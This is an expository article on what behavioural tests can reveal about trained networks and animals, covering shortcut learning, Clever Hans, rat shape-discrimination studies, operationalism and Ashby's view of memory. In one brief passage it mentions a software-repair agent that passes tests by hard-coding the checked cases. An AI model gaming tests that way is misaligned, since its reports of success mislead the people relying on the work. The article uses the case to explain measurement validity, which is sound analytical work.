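# Inferring what a trained network has learned from its behaviour: tests for categories and memory

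## What a behavioural test can and cannot observe

In a behavioural test of a trained network, an experimenter presents inputs, records the outputs and infers from them what the network has learned. The experimenter usually states the conclusion in everyday terms, such as that the network "has the category square" or "remembers" a passage of text. Psychologists developed many of these procedures for animals, which cannot describe what they see. Engineers adopted them for machines in the 1950s and 1960s, and researchers now apply them to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The tests have always had much the same difficulty, because the experimenter observes only responses, while the conclusion seems to describe something inside the animal or machine.

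A neural network consists of simple units that send signals to one another through connections of different strengths, called weights. A training procedure presents examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs are close enough to the desired ones. Nobody writes down the resulting rule. Rosenblatt (1962), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, described an early family of such networks, the perceptrons. Each had sensory units that respond to the environment and output units whose signals an experimenter can observe directly.

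A behavioural test records a network's outputs on chosen inputs, without examining its weights or the activity of its internal units. AI auditors call this black-box access. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare it to ordinary use of ChatGPT, where a person sees only the query and the response. They argue that such evidence definitely comes from the system under test, and that the same test still works when the mechanism changes. The tester can also try inputs that have not yet come up in use. The limits Cen and Alur list are those that matter to auditors, such as being unable to observe what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Claims about categories and memory are limited for a different reason, because many different internal rules can give the same outputs on the inputs the tester chose.

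### Four rules for one training record

Suppose a network receives pictures on a grid of 16 by 16 cells, each cell dark or light. Every training picture shows the outline of either a square five cells wide or a circle of the same width. On a grid this coarse, the circle is the square's outline without its four corner cells. The training set includes each figure at every position where it fits in the left half of the grid, which makes 48 squares and 48 circles. After training, the network outputs "yes" for all the squares and "no" for all the circles.

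At least four rules would produce this perfect record:

1. A stored list. The system keeps the 48 square pictures and answers "yes" only to an exact copy of one of them.
2. Overlap. The system compares a new picture with all 96 stored ones, counting the dark cells that the two share as a fraction of the cells that are dark in either. It gives the answer that belongs to the closest match, and "no" if nothing overlaps.
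3. A local cue. The system answers "yes" if it finds a right-angled corner anywhere, meaning a dark cell with one dark neighbour beside it and another above or below it.
4. Four equal sides. The system answers "yes" if the picture consists of one upright outline whose four equal sides meet at right angles.

All four resemble models from the theory of human vision. *Visual cognition* (Pinker, 1984) reviews template models, which match the input against stored replicas, as the list and the overlap rule do. It also reviews feature models, which register the parts of a shape but generally not their arrangement, and structural descriptions, which state how the parts relate. The corner rule is about the smallest feature model possible, and it would do so well here because these squares and circles differ only in their corners. Pinker explains that when the set of shapes is small and fixed, a few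 features can exploit the minimal contrasts between the members, but a new member can then fool the system.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give an example of the same kind in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a three-layer network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have solved the task by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to chance when location no longer depended on shape, so it had learned location. More test pictures from the same source would not have revealed this. A cue that gives right answers on the training and test material but is not the property the experimenter had in mind is called a *shortcut*.

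### Which test separates which rules

The training record in the square example is the result of a *discrimination test*, which measures whether a system responds differently to two stimuli or two classes of stimuli. Rosenblatt explained that such an experiment needs at least two kinds of stimulus, because a system that answers "yes" to everything would pass a test that used only squares.

A *generalization test* measures whether the learned response carries over to stimuli that the trainer did not use. In what Rosenblatt called *pure generalization*, the new stimulus activates none of the input points that were active in training, as when a system learns a square on the left of its retina (the input grid) and is then shown one on the right. If old and new stimuli share input points, the system may succeed only because of what he called a rough approximation to identity, and he preferred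 to count such success as discrimination.

A *category* is a class of stimuli that a system treats alike and separates from others, so a claim that a system has one needs evidence of both invariance and selectivity. *Invariance* means giving the same response when a stimulus changes in a way that should not matter. Rosenblatt thought similarity rests mainly on a group of transformations that stimuli undergo in the physical world, such as movement, rotation and change of size. *Selectivity* means withholding the response from stimuli outside the category.

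The table gives each rule's answers to six pictures. The "one cell" square is one column beyond the last training position. The next four pictures are entirely in the right half of the grid, where no training figure appeared. The larger square is eight cells on a side, the rectangle is five cells wide and eight high, and the disconnected corners are a square five cells on a side with the middle cell of each side removed.

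| Rule | Seen square | Square moved one cell | Square moved to right half | Larger square | Rectangle | Four disconnected corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored list | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Overlap | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Right-angled corner | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Four equal sides | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

The one-cell shift distinguishes the list from the overlap rule. The shifted square shares 8 of 24 dark cells with the nearest stored square and 6 of 22 with the nearest stored circle, so the overlap rule still gives "yes". Both the list and the overlap rule fail when the square is moved to the right half, which is a test of pure generalization.

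Moving or enlarging a square does not change the corner rule's answer. The grid has room for 1,015 upright square outlines, counting every position and every size from three cells a side to sixteen, and the corner rule gives "yes" to all of them. A tester could try the entire set and find perfect invariance to position and size, even though the system never registers a side. The tester would need the rectangle or the disconnected corners to discover this. Geirhos and colleagues use the term excessive invariance for the counterpart in real networks, where the answer stays the same although almost everything a person would rely on changes.

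The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. The stored list gives the right answer, "no", for the rectangle and the corners because it rejects anything new. A tester who used only these two pictures could not tell the list from the four-sides rule. If the tester draws the larger square in the left half, the overlap rule gives "yes", since the figure shares more with a stored square than with any stored circle. A size test in the old location would not have ruled out the overlap rule. One picture of each kind is also too few for testing a real network, because a system that guesses is right half the time. Its chance of getting all of ten new pictures right is one in 1,024.

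Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, state the general problem in symbols. A test gives two systems, π<sub>A</sub> and π<sub>B</sub>, the scores M(π<sub>A</sub>) and M(π<sub>B</sub>), and φ is the property of interest. If M(π<sub>A</sub>) = M(π<sub>B</sub>) while φ(π<sub>A</sub>) ≠ φ(π<sub>B</sub>), the score does not identify the property. The tester needs a further measurement, B, that differs whenever φ does. Their example is a pair of software-repair agents that both pass the tests, one by hard-coding the cases the tests check and the other by correcting the underlying fault.

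In the square example, M is the share of right answers on the 96 training pictures, and all four rules score 100%. B is the six columns of the table. No two rows agree, so B can identify the rule, but only among these four candidates. A fifth rule could be to answer "yes" if the figure is in one piece, is as wide as it is high, and has a right-angled corner. Its row would match that of the four-sides rule in every column. A bent line with two equal arms, like a capital L, would separate the two rules, but somebody could then propose a sixth. The grid allows 2<sup>256</sup> pictures, roughly 10<sup>77</sup>, so no tester could try them all.

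### A criterion as the meaning of a word, or as evidence

One way out is to say that the word means passing the test. The idea goes back to the physicist Percy Bridgman, who argued in *The logic of modern physics* (1927) that the concept of length involves only the operations a physicist performs to measure it: "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations." On this view, a concept has no meaning in regions that no experiment has reached. Psychologists adopted the idea eagerly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, treated hunger as time since the last feeding. The same entry reports that Bridgman admitted in 1938 that his formula went too far when taken out of context.

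An *operational criterion* is a rule specifying which observable results entitle an experimenter to apply a term. For the grid, the criterion might be that a system has the category square if it gives at least 95 right answers to 100 squares and circles of new sizes in new positions. The corner rule gets all 100 right. If the criterion is the meaning of the phrase, a system using that rule has the category square, and the rectangle belongs to some other concept. Nobody can then ask whether the test was a good one, because a test that defines its own concept is automatically valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this objection to Donald Gillies.

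The other course is to treat the result as evidence. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as an attribute that the researcher postulates and assumes to show up in test performance. They pointed out that a theorist who thinks of hunger as a need of the tissues will not equate it with hours without food, because two animals may have spent different amounts of energy in those hours. On this view, a score always has rival explanations, and the researcher looks for results that eliminate them. The corner rule is one such explanation, and a "no" to the rectangle would eliminate it.

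Claims about trained networks mostly need this second reading, because people use them to predict what a network will do. Someone who hears that a network has the category square will expect it to reject a rectangle, but passing a test of moved squares does not justify that expectation. An explicit criterion is still useful. In an interview with Sutton (2025), *Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart*, the philosopher Uljana Feest argues that most early psychologists of this school used such definitions as tools for investigating things they did not yet understand. A fixed pass mark does the same for the grid. It lets two laboratories compare results, and they can replace it once somebody thinks of testing a rectangle.

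### What the answers show about the inside

An *internal representation* is a state inside the system that carries information about something and that the system uses in producing its responses. Rosenblatt noted that an image on the retina does not by itself show that an organism has access to what the image contains; the experimenter must also show that the information can control some specified set of responses. In his example, a man stops automatically at a red light but cannot say afterwards why he stopped, so the information controlled his movements but not his speech.

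If the network answers "yes" to squares and "no" to circles in the right half of the grid, its output depends on something that distinguishes the two figures and is not tied to the particular cells used in training. The test cannot show what form that something takes. A list of all 1,015 upright squares would give the same answer as the four-sides rule to every one of the 2<sup>256</sup> possible pictures, so no choice of pictures could separate them. Pinker mentions a similar scheme, storing a separate template for each displacement, rotation and size, as one way to rescue template models. Mathematical proofs have established some of what outputs can determine about the structure behind them, and some of the limits.

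A wrong answer also needs interpreting, because a system may fail a test despite having the ability being tested. *Performance* is what a system does on a given test, and *competence* is what it can do under suitable conditions. A shortcut can produce good performance without competence. Cherep and colleagues draw attention to the opposite case, citing the primatologist Frans de Waal's warning to students of animal minds that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Suppose a system applies the four-sides rule, but its input stage takes in only a seven-cell-wide window centred on the figure. It will answer "no" to the eight-cell square, as the stored list does, and a tester might report that it cannot handle a change of size. A six-cell square would distinguish the two systems, because it fits inside the window but is not on the list.

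## Shape discrimination in animals, 1907 to 1957

Animal psychologists were dealing with rival rules of this kind half a century before the perceptron. A famous early case is Clever Hans, a Berlin horse that seemed to read, count and do arithmetic, tapping out his answers with a forefoot. He was usually right, even when someone other than his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, asked the questions. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst published *Clever Hans*, which reported the tests that explained how the horse did it.

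### Clever Hans and the questioner who knew the answer

Pfungst compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which he did not. To test reading, he showed Hans number cards that no one present could see. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the sum.

| Task | Right answers, questioner knew | Right answers, questioner did not know |
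|---|---|---|
| Tapping the number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word among placards | 100% of 14 | 0% of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Hans had the same kind of card or number to work from in both conditions, so reading and arithmetic could not explain his success. He depended on someone who knew the answer, but not necessarily the questioner. Pfungst discovered this when he asked Hans on which weekdays certain dates fell. Hans got 4 of 14 right, and his keeper, who was standing by, turned out to know those four answers.

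These trials did not show how Hans got the answer. Pfungst next put large blinders on him so that he could hear the questioner but not see him. Hans got 6% right in the 35 trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and 89% in the 56 in which he could. In 39 of 108 earlier trials with smaller blinders, nobody could tell whether Hans had looked around the edge, and he got 72% of those 39 right. Von Osten counted such doubtful trials as trials without sight, which made vision look unnecessary.

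Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, the questioner bent forward slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, the questioner's head made a barely visible, involuntary jerk upward, and Hans stopped. Observers timed both movements with stopwatches and found that the horse reacted 0.45 seconds after the jerk on average. Pfungst then gave the signals on purpose. If he asked for 13 but stayed bent until he had counted 20, Hans tapped 20. Pfungst had therefore shown that Hans failed without the cue and that the cue alone could produce any answer.

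Pfungst also tested the horse's memory. Somebody told Hans a number or a weekday while the questioner was away, and the questioner came back and asked for it. Hans got 2 of 10 right, and Pfungst concluded that the horse could not respond to a number spoken a moment before. But Hans had learned to tap until a head moved, so his taps were a poor guide to anything he might have remembered.

### Lashley's jumping stand

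A rat choosing between two printed figures gets no help from a questioner, but it may still use something other than the shape. Early experimenters disagreed about whether rats see patterns at all. Zoccolan (2015) recounts in *Invariant visual object recognition and shape processing in rats* that some found little or no pattern vision in albino rats, while others found that white rats could tell an upright triangle from an inverted one. The American psychologist Karl Lashley largely settled the matter in the 1930s with the jumping stand, an apparatus he introduced in 1930.

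The rat sits on a stand facing two cards 20 centimetres away, each with a figure on it, and has to jump at one of them. A light spring holds the card with the correct figure, so the card falls back when the rat hits it, and the rat lands on a platform with food. The other card does not give way, and a rat that jumps at it drops into a net. Pigmented rats learned in this way to distinguish a triangle from a circle, a triangle from a cross, and an upright triangle from an inverted one.

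To test generalization as well as discrimination, Lashley replaced both figures with altered versions and gave the rat food whichever card it chose. The rats kept to their learned choice when he changed the figures' size, broke up their surface or outline, or added irrelevant lines. They also kept to it when he changed the brightness, as long as a figure lighter than its background stayed lighter. They tolerated only a little rotation. Lashley concluded in 1938 that rats must have "some primitive generalization of form which goes beyond the recognition of identical elements."

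Paul Fields, who worked with white rats in the same period, studied their responses to figures as a case of concept formation, though his results hardly required so strong a term. Both men found that rats stopped making the learned choice when the contrast was reversed, as when a white triangle on black became a black triangle on white. Lashley also covered parts of the figures and found that most of his rats were not reacting to the whole figure. They usually relied on its lower or inner margin, and some used the distance between the figure and the frame or a conspicuous projecting point.

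This was also not pure generalization in Rosenblatt's sense. A rat on a stand can move its head and eyes before it jumps, so Lashley could not control which receptors the new figure stimulated.

### Klüver's equivalent and non-equivalent stimuli

Heinrich Klüver, a German-born psychologist in Chicago and a friend of Lashley's, made such substitutions into a general method, which he set out in *Behavior Mechanisms in Monkeys* (1933). Whether and why an animal treats different stimuli as equivalent was his overriding interest, according to Thomas (2012), in *Kluver, H*. Nahm and Pribram (1998), in *Heinrich Klüver*, describe his apparatus as a horizontal platform with two strings on it. Objects of different weight, colour or texture were at the ends of the strings, and the monkey pulled one in. The method has four steps:

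1. Train the animal on one pair of stimuli until it reliably chooses the correct one, for example the darker of two discs.
2. Present an altered pair, without any training on it.
3. List the altered pair as equivalent if the learned choice carries over, and as non-equivalent if it does not. Repeat with many alterations.
4. Look for a property that all the equivalent pairs have and the non-equivalent pairs lack. This is the property that controlled the animal's choice.

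Suppose the training discs reflect 20% and 40% of the light, and the monkey has learned to pull in the 20% disc. The experimenter then offers discs of 10% and 20%. The monkey will choose the 10% disc if it has learned to take the darker one, and the 20% disc if it has learned to take a particular grey. Replacing the discs with squares would show whether shape matters.

The two lists give evidence of both invariance and selectivity, which a single transfer test cannot do. The difficulty comes in the fourth step, because more than one property may fit both lists. In Lashley's results, the equivalent list contains changes of size, broken outlines and added lines, and the non-equivalent list contains reversed contrast and most rotations. The rats may have recognised shapes, as long as these were upright and had the familiar contrast. Zoccolan points to a simpler possibility, that a rat that sees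 both cards at once can compare the brightness of their lower halves. The lower half of a white square is brighter than that of a white triangle, and it stays brighter if both figures grow, shrink or dim together. Reversing the contrast makes it the darker one, so this rule can explain the failure under reversed contrast as well as the successes.

Dodwell (1957), in *Shape Recognition in Rats*, had already questioned whether some of Lashley's experiments were about shape at all. He argued in particular that Lashley's result with a square and a circle could not support the psychologist J. A. Deutsch's theory of shape recognition.

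Giving food on every test trial could distort the results in two ways. A rat that jumped at the right card by chance on the first trial was fed and might repeat the choice, which would look like transfer. Another rat might learn that its choice made no difference and always jump to the same side. Lashley reported this even with figures that had given perfect transfer earlier. As Zoccolan explains, the first effect makes rats look better at generalizing and the second makes them look worse, so averaging over many animals helps. Lashley, however, tested only a few rats in each condition.

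An animal may also treat a new stimulus as equivalent to the old one because it has trouble telling them apart, as the psychology course text *Attention & Categorization* points out. A claim that the animal has learned a category is more convincing if the animal can distinguish the members but still treats them alike.

Isadore Krechevsky, who also used the jumping stand, obtained a similar result. He trained rats to choose small squares arranged in rows over the same squares arranged in columns. When he then offered them the rows alongside a new pattern of continuous horizontal stripes, they chose the stripes in the large majority of trials. They could evidently tell the two patterns apart, and they preferred the more strongly horizontal one. Dodwell later showed that a preference for novelty could not explain this. He trained rats to choose columns and avoid rows, and when he offered them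 rows and horizontal stripes, they chose the familiar rows, apparently because these were less horizontal.

Zoccolan thinks that nerve cells in the rat's primary visual cortex, which respond to edges at particular angles, could account for much of this. But the preference for stripes did not appear in rats that had learned to choose rows over an X made of fewer squares, a problem they could solve by overall brightness. What a rat learns about a figure therefore depends partly on the alternative it must reject during training.

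### Whether equivalence is innate or learned

A rat that responds to a large triangle as it did to a small one may have been born with a visual system that works this way, or it may have learned from months of seeing things at various distances that size often does not matter. Klüver's method cannot distinguish these explanations if the animal is already an adult when the experiment starts.

Donald Hebb, a student of Lashley's, studied the question by controlling what animals saw early in life. His 1936 thesis, according to the encyclopedia entry *Hebb, Donald Olding*, was about how a lack of early visual experience affects the learning of brightness and size discriminations. He published it as "The Innate Organization of Visual Activity." By the time he wrote *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), he gave learning a much larger role. He still held that an animal sees a figure as a unit distinct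 from its background without having to learn to, but he thought it needed long experience to recognise the figure as a triangle, similar to other triangles and different from squares. A notice in the journal Psycoloquy calls Lashley's theories nativistic and Hebb's empiricistic.

If Hebb was right, Klüver's two lists partly reflect an animal's upbringing. Two animals with the same kind of visual system could then produce different lists after the same training.

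### Squares against rectangles

A square and a rectangle both have four right-angled corners, so the corner rule that worked for squares and circles does not work here. They differ in the ratio of their side lengths, but a particular square and a particular rectangle will usually also differ in height, width or area. An experimenter has to find out which of these differences the rat has learned.

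*Shape Discrimination by Rats* (1964) reports an experiment in which sixteen rats were trained to tell two shapes apart. Different rats saw the shapes in different orientations. Each rat trained first with the correct shape alone, then with both shapes side by side, and then with the two shapes one after the other. The tests presented 18 transfer shapes one at a time. This avoided the weakness of the jumping stand, which let animals compare two figures directly.

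Unlike octopuses, the rats transferred completely to outline versions of the shapes. They did not transfer from a rectangle in one orientation to rectangles in others. Replacing a vertical rectangle with a horizontal one, or the reverse, produced negative transfer, meaning that the earlier training worked against the correct response. This should not have happened if a rat had learned the category "rectangle", but it makes sense if the rat had learned something like "taller than it is wide". A square lies between a vertical rectangle and a horizontal one on a scale from tall to wide, so a rat trained to respond to the vertical rectangle would find the horizontal one even less like it than the square was.

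In the same decade the psychologist N. S. Sutherland and his colleagues tried to turn such lists into a measurement. As Zoccolan reports, they trained rats to tell a compact diamond-like shape from a spread-out hourglass-like one, then tested 20 new shapes. The rats treated circles, triangles and squares as diamonds, and crosses and the letters H and U as hourglasses. The ranking of the shapes correlated strongly with outline length divided by the square root of area. At any size, this ratio is about 3.5 for a circle, 4 for a square and 5.4 for a cross made of five equal squares. However, the tests with single shapes had only ten trials per shape, and area or local brightness may have varied along with the ratio. A rat that relied on this ratio would find it hard to tell a square from a rectangle twice as long as it is wide, which has a ratio of 4.2.

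Minini and Jeffery returned to the problem in 2006 with a touchscreen. In their first experiment, rats learned to choose between a white square and an inverted white triangle of equal area and luminance on a black background. The rats still chose correctly when both figures were rotated together by up to 50 or 60 degrees. On its own, this result would have looked like good evidence for shape recognition.

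When only the square was moved up the screen, the rats' performance fell to about chance, but moving only the triangle up made no difference. In the training display, the square had more white than the triangle in the lower part of the screen. Raising the square reversed this relation, but raising the triangle did not. Dimming the square did not reduce performance, so the rats seem to have compared the area of the bright regions rather than the amount of light. Researchers later found shortcuts of this kind in image networks.

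Zoccolan objects that the rats did not ignore shape completely. If only the lower part of the screen had mattered, raising the square should have made them choose wrongly almost every time, but their accuracy fell only to around chance. They did choose wrongly when the triangle stood on its base and the square on its corner, when the bottom of each figure also looked like the bottom of the other figure in training.

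Vermaercke and Op de Beeck, whose work Zoccolan also reviews, mapped the cue more directly by covering random parts of a triangle and a square with blobs and recording which visible parts went with correct choices. Their rats relied mostly on the lower part of the display, but when the blobs hid it, the rats still chose correctly about 70% of the time by using the top. An animal may therefore have a second cue that it uses only when the first is missing.

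Minini and Jeffery designed their second experiment to make the brightness strategy useless. Rats had to choose between squares and rectangles that varied in size and location, so that only aspect ratio, the ratio of height to width, consistently predicted the reward. The rats learned very slowly, and after about 70 sessions they were right about 65% of the time, which is significantly but only slightly better than chance. Minini and Jeffery concluded that rats may be able to use aspect ratio but do so only when nothing else works. They also allowed that the rats might have failed to discover shape because of the constraints of the task rather than a limit of their vision.

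### Transfer without feedback

Zoccolan, Oertelt and colleagues (2009) focus on that last possibility in *A rodent model for the study of invariant visual object recognition*. They changed Lashley's task in two ways that answer the main objections to it. The rat saw one object at a time and reported which it was by licking a tube on the left or right, so it could not compare two figures directly. On some trials with new views, it also received no feedback.

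The stimuli were computer images of two solid objects, each with three lobes. Six rats first learned to tell the objects apart in a single view, which took about 25 sessions. They then learned to do so when either the size varied between 15 and 40 degrees of visual angle or the object was turned up to 60 degrees to either side, but never both. This made 14 trained views of each object. The test combined six sizes with nine rotations, adding 40 new views of each.

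The rats chose correctly about 75% of the time on new views without feedback, and did equally well on new views of similar size with feedback. They were above chance the first time they saw the new views and did not improve with repetition, so they had not learned the answers during the test. The experimenters then changed the lighting on the objects or tilted them up or down, neither of which the rats had experienced in training, and again gave no feedback. The rats performed above chance on all 15 tilted views and on 14 of 15 new lighting conditions, failing only on the image that was by far the darkest.

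The evidence suggests that the rats did not manage this by comparing each picture with stored ones, as the overlap rule does. Zoccolan and colleagues calculated that two views of the same object differed, pixel by pixel, almost twice as much on average as the two objects did at the same size and rotation. This average does not fully exclude the overlap rule, because each of the 40 new views differed only in size from a view used in training. The lighting tests are stronger evidence. In many of them the new light reversed which parts of an object were bright and which were dark, which should have made a comparison of pixels much less accurate.

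Some of the rats' tolerance might still have come from their long training with varied views, and Zoccolan describes a later experiment by Tafazoli and colleagues that tested this. They flashed one object for about 50 milliseconds before a test image that blended the two objects. The flash biased the rats towards reporting that object, even when it was flashed at a size, position or angle they had never seen. The effect was weaker for larger rotations and not significant for some combined changes of size and position. Training on the new views then raised accuracy to between 80% and 90%, so the rats had some tolerance from the start and gained the rest through training.

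The 2009 results give a reason to reinterpret the earlier failures. Zoccolan and colleagues point out that, in Minini and Jeffery's first task, comparing the brightness of the lower part of the screen was a valid way to earn a reward. They trained their own rats on views for which no such simple cue worked, and they think this probably pushed the rats towards a more general strategy. An animal that uses a shortcut when one is available may therefore still be capable of a more general strategy.

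They say that the rats meet a reasonable operational definition of invariant object recognition, but that this does not require a three-dimensional model of the object in the rat's brain. A detector for one lobe would be enough if it tolerated the same changes in size, angle and lighting. The experiment also tested invariance far more thoroughly than selectivity, because the rats only had to tell one object from one other and never saw a third object that shared a lobe with the first. Experiments on pigeons with photographs, which began in the 1960s, used many different members of each class.

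## Memory as something an observer infers, 1956 to 1959

Pfungst tested whether a past event still affected Clever Hans's answers by asking the horse for a number that somebody had told it a moment earlier. Memory tests have a difficulty that shape tests do not, because the event is over by the time the response comes, and the experimenter usually cannot see what connects the two, whether it is inside the animal or machine or somewhere around it. In the late 1950s several writers worked out how much an experimenter can infer from the responses alone.

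### Ashby's two observers

W. Ross Ashby was an English psychiatrist and an early writer on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he argued that whether a system has memory depends partly on how much of it the observer can see.

His example is a box with two interacting parts, A and Z, which receive the same input. Part A shows behaviour B only when the input is α and Z is in state y. Z is in state y only if the input was μ one step earlier.

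Observer One can see both parts and the input. Observer One finds that B appears whenever the input is α and Z is at y, and can therefore predict B without referring to the past. Observer Two can see A and the input but not Z. The box looks unreliable to Observer Two, because α sometimes produces B and sometimes does not. Observer Two then looks at earlier inputs and finds that B appears when μ came just before α, and never otherwise. Observer One can say that the box has no memory, since its present state explains everything it does, while Observer Two can say that it must have a memory.

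Both observers predict perfectly, because Z is at y now exactly when the input was μ a step earlier. Ashby draws a general rule from this. Suppose a system's present state and input determine what it does next, but an observer who sees only part of the system cannot predict it. The observer may be able to predict it by taking the past into account, and in Ashby's view that is what it means to assume that the system has a memory.

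Ashby also gives two familiar examples. In the first, a calculator produces a 1 if a certain point on its magnetic tape has positive magnetisation and a 2 if it has negative. Ten minutes ago an operator either closed a switch, which made the point positive, or left it open, which made it negative. Someone who can read the tape can predict the next number from it, while someone who cannot has to ask what the operator did, and will insist that the machine has a memory. In the second, a car passes while Ashby is visiting a friend, and the friend's dog rushes to a corner and cringes. Ashby cannot make sense of this until the friend explains that a car ran over the dog six months ago. He warns that people who say the dog "has" memory may start looking for a thing inside it, as though memory were like a patch of black hair.

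His conclusion is that memory is not a wholly objective property of a system: "it is a relation between a system and an observer".

### Whether the trace depends on the observer

The obvious objection is that the magnetised point is on the tape whether or not anybody can read it. Ashby's examples require this, because if Z did not stay in state y after the input changed, Two could not predict anything from the past. The two observers would also agree that the calculator would have produced a 2 if the operator had left the switch open. They differ only in whether they need to mention the switch to make a prediction. Ashby has shown that the need to appeal to memory varies with the observer, though the past event's effect on the present response does not.

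Part of Ashby's argument holds despite the objection. A positive point on the tape does not by itself show that the tape is a memory of the switch, because a tape magnetised the same way at the factory would look identical and also produce a 1. An observer who can read the point must also know that closing the switch makes it positive before calling it a memory. Ashby writes that the properties of memory belong to a "coding" rather than to a simple thing.

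He also points out that the observers are talking about different machines, since one counts the tape as part of the machine, along with the calculator and the switch, and the other does not. Much of the apparent dependence on the observer comes from this difference. Once they agree on what belongs to the system and what counts as its input, they can test whether a past event affects it.

### A criterion based on history

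This suggests an operational criterion for memory. A system remembers an event if its later responses to the same input depend on whether the event occurred. Let *h* be a history that includes the event, *h*′ the same history without it, and R(*h*, *x*) the response to a later input *x* after history *h*. The system remembers the event if R(*h*, *x*) ≠ R(*h*′, *x*) for at least one *x*. If the responses are partly random, the tester compares how often each response occurs after *h* and after *h*′.

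Holding the input fixed rules out a response to something that is still there. The comparison with *h*′ is equally important, and the story about the dog doesn't include it. The dog might have cringed at cars all its life. To show that the accident caused the cringing, the friend would need to know how the dog behaved before the accident, or how similar dogs that have never been hit by a car behave.

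This criterion counts more things as memory than everyday usage does. If the accident had left the dog with a limp, its walk would depend on whether the accident occurred, so the limp would count as a memory of it. An experimenter who wants something closer to the everyday meaning can also require, for example, that the response show which of several possible events took place. A negative result is weak evidence that there is no memory, because the tester may not have found an *x* that brings out a difference in the responses. This may have happened with Hans, who had learned to watch heads.

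Whether a trained network has memory again depends on what counts as part of the system. Training changes the weights, so a network can remember a training example for as long as the network exists. In a chatbot, the weights usually stay fixed during a conversation, and the program resends the earlier messages to the language model with each new one. Those messages are then part of the model's present input. If the tester holds that input fixed, the model's response does not otherwise depend on what was said before, so the model alone does not remember the conversation. The chatbot as a whole does remember it, because the chatbot includes the stored messages.

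### Hunter's delayed-reaction test

Psychologists had used a test of this form long before Ashby wrote. Hunter (1913), in *The delayed reaction in animals and children*, published the work as a monograph after submitting it as his doctoral thesis at the University of Chicago. Graham (1958), in *Walter Samuel Hunter*, describes the procedure:

1. The experimenter presents a stimulus, such as a light, at one place.
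2. The experimenter removes it.
3. After a delay, the animal goes to one of the possible places, and gets food only if the light was there.

When the animal chooses, nothing in the apparatus shows where the light was. If the animal goes to the right place more often than it would by chance, its choice depends on an event that is over, so it meets the criterion.

Hunter's rats succeeded by pointing their bodies at the light and holding that position until they could move. In Graham's phrase, the rat was "following his nose". Raccoons, monkeys and humans could turn away during the delay and still choose correctly. Hunter later found the same in his daughter Thayer when she was between 13 and 16 months old. He called memory that survives a change of position a "symbolic process".

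Whether the rats remembered the light depends, again, on what counts as the system. If the system is the whole rat, its posture is a state of the system, and the rat meets the criterion. If the system is only the rat's brain, posture is part of the input the brain receives at the moment of choice. That input differs depending on whether the light was on the left or the right, so the tester has not held the input fixed and the criterion is not met. A mark left in the surroundings raises the same problem. A rat that finds its way by its own scent trail needs to retain only the habit of following or avoiding the trail.

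Later experimenters treated both possibilities as practical problems. *The BACHD Rat Model of Huntington Disease Shows Signs of Fronto-Striatal Dysfunction* (2017) describes two tests in which rats had to choose a lever after a delay. At the longest delays, correct choices were correlated with a preference for the correct lever throughout the delay. Posture could therefore carry the information, although a rat may also turn towards the lever because it remembers which one is correct.

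One remedy is to give the rat something else to do during the delay. In *Age-Related Declines in Prefrontal Cortical Expression of Metabotropic Glutamate Receptors* (2018), rats had to poke their noses into a food trough to trigger the choice. They could not predict when the delay would end, so they poked continuously. This made it harder to wait in front of a lever, though the experimenters claimed only that it made that strategy less likely.

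Restraining the animal is a stricter control. *Comparative Overview of Visuospatial Working Memory in Monkeys and Rats* (2016) describes rats that lay with their heads fixed and their bodies loosely restrained. A small lamp lit up on the left or right. After a delay, typically two seconds, two spouts moved towards the rat's mouth, and the rat had to lick the one on the side where the lamp had lit up. Within two or three weeks the rats were right more than 80% of the time. This suggests that Hunter's rats held a posture because it was an easy way to get the food, and that their performance was a poor measure of what they were able to do.

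The same experimenters recorded a nerve cell in the front of the brain that was more active during the delay on left trials than on right ones, so they could see some of what Ashby had hidden in Z. But the cell's activity might have reflected a plan to lick left rather than a record of where the lamp had been, since the two always go together in this task.

Experimenters deal with marks outside the animal by removing or displacing them. In *Interaction Between HCN and Slack Channels Regulates mPFC Pyramidal Cell Excitability* (2023), rats had to choose the arm of a T-shaped maze they had not visited on the previous trial, and the experimenters wiped the choice point with alcohol each time to remove scent trails. *Ablating Adult Neurogenesis in the Rat Has No Effect on Spatial Processing* (2013) describes a stronger precaution. Rats visited three arms of a maze, spent 1, 20 or 60 minutes in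 a new cage, and then had to find the three remaining arms that held food. During the delay, the experimenters cleaned the maze and rotated it by 60 degrees, so any remaining scent was no longer where the rat had left it.

Other researchers used the length of delay to compare species. *Comparative behavior of primates* (1932) reported tests of 24 zoo animals with delays from zero to more than 180 seconds, in which ability increased from the lemur and the South American monkeys to the apes. There were only one lemur and two apes, however, and individuals differed markedly, so the ranking may partly reflect which animals the zoo had.

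### Moore's sealed machines

Hunter and Ashby each considered whether one event had left a trace. Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, asked how much an experimenter could learn about an entire machine from its inputs and outputs. His paper "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956) uses imaginary experiments ("Gedanken" is German for "thoughts") to show what any real experiment could achieve.

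Moore's machines have a finite number of internal states. At each step the machine gives an output that depends on its state, and the next input moves it to a new state according to a fixed table. The state is therefore all the machine retains of its past inputs. The experimenter may enter any finite sequence of inputs but may not open the machine.

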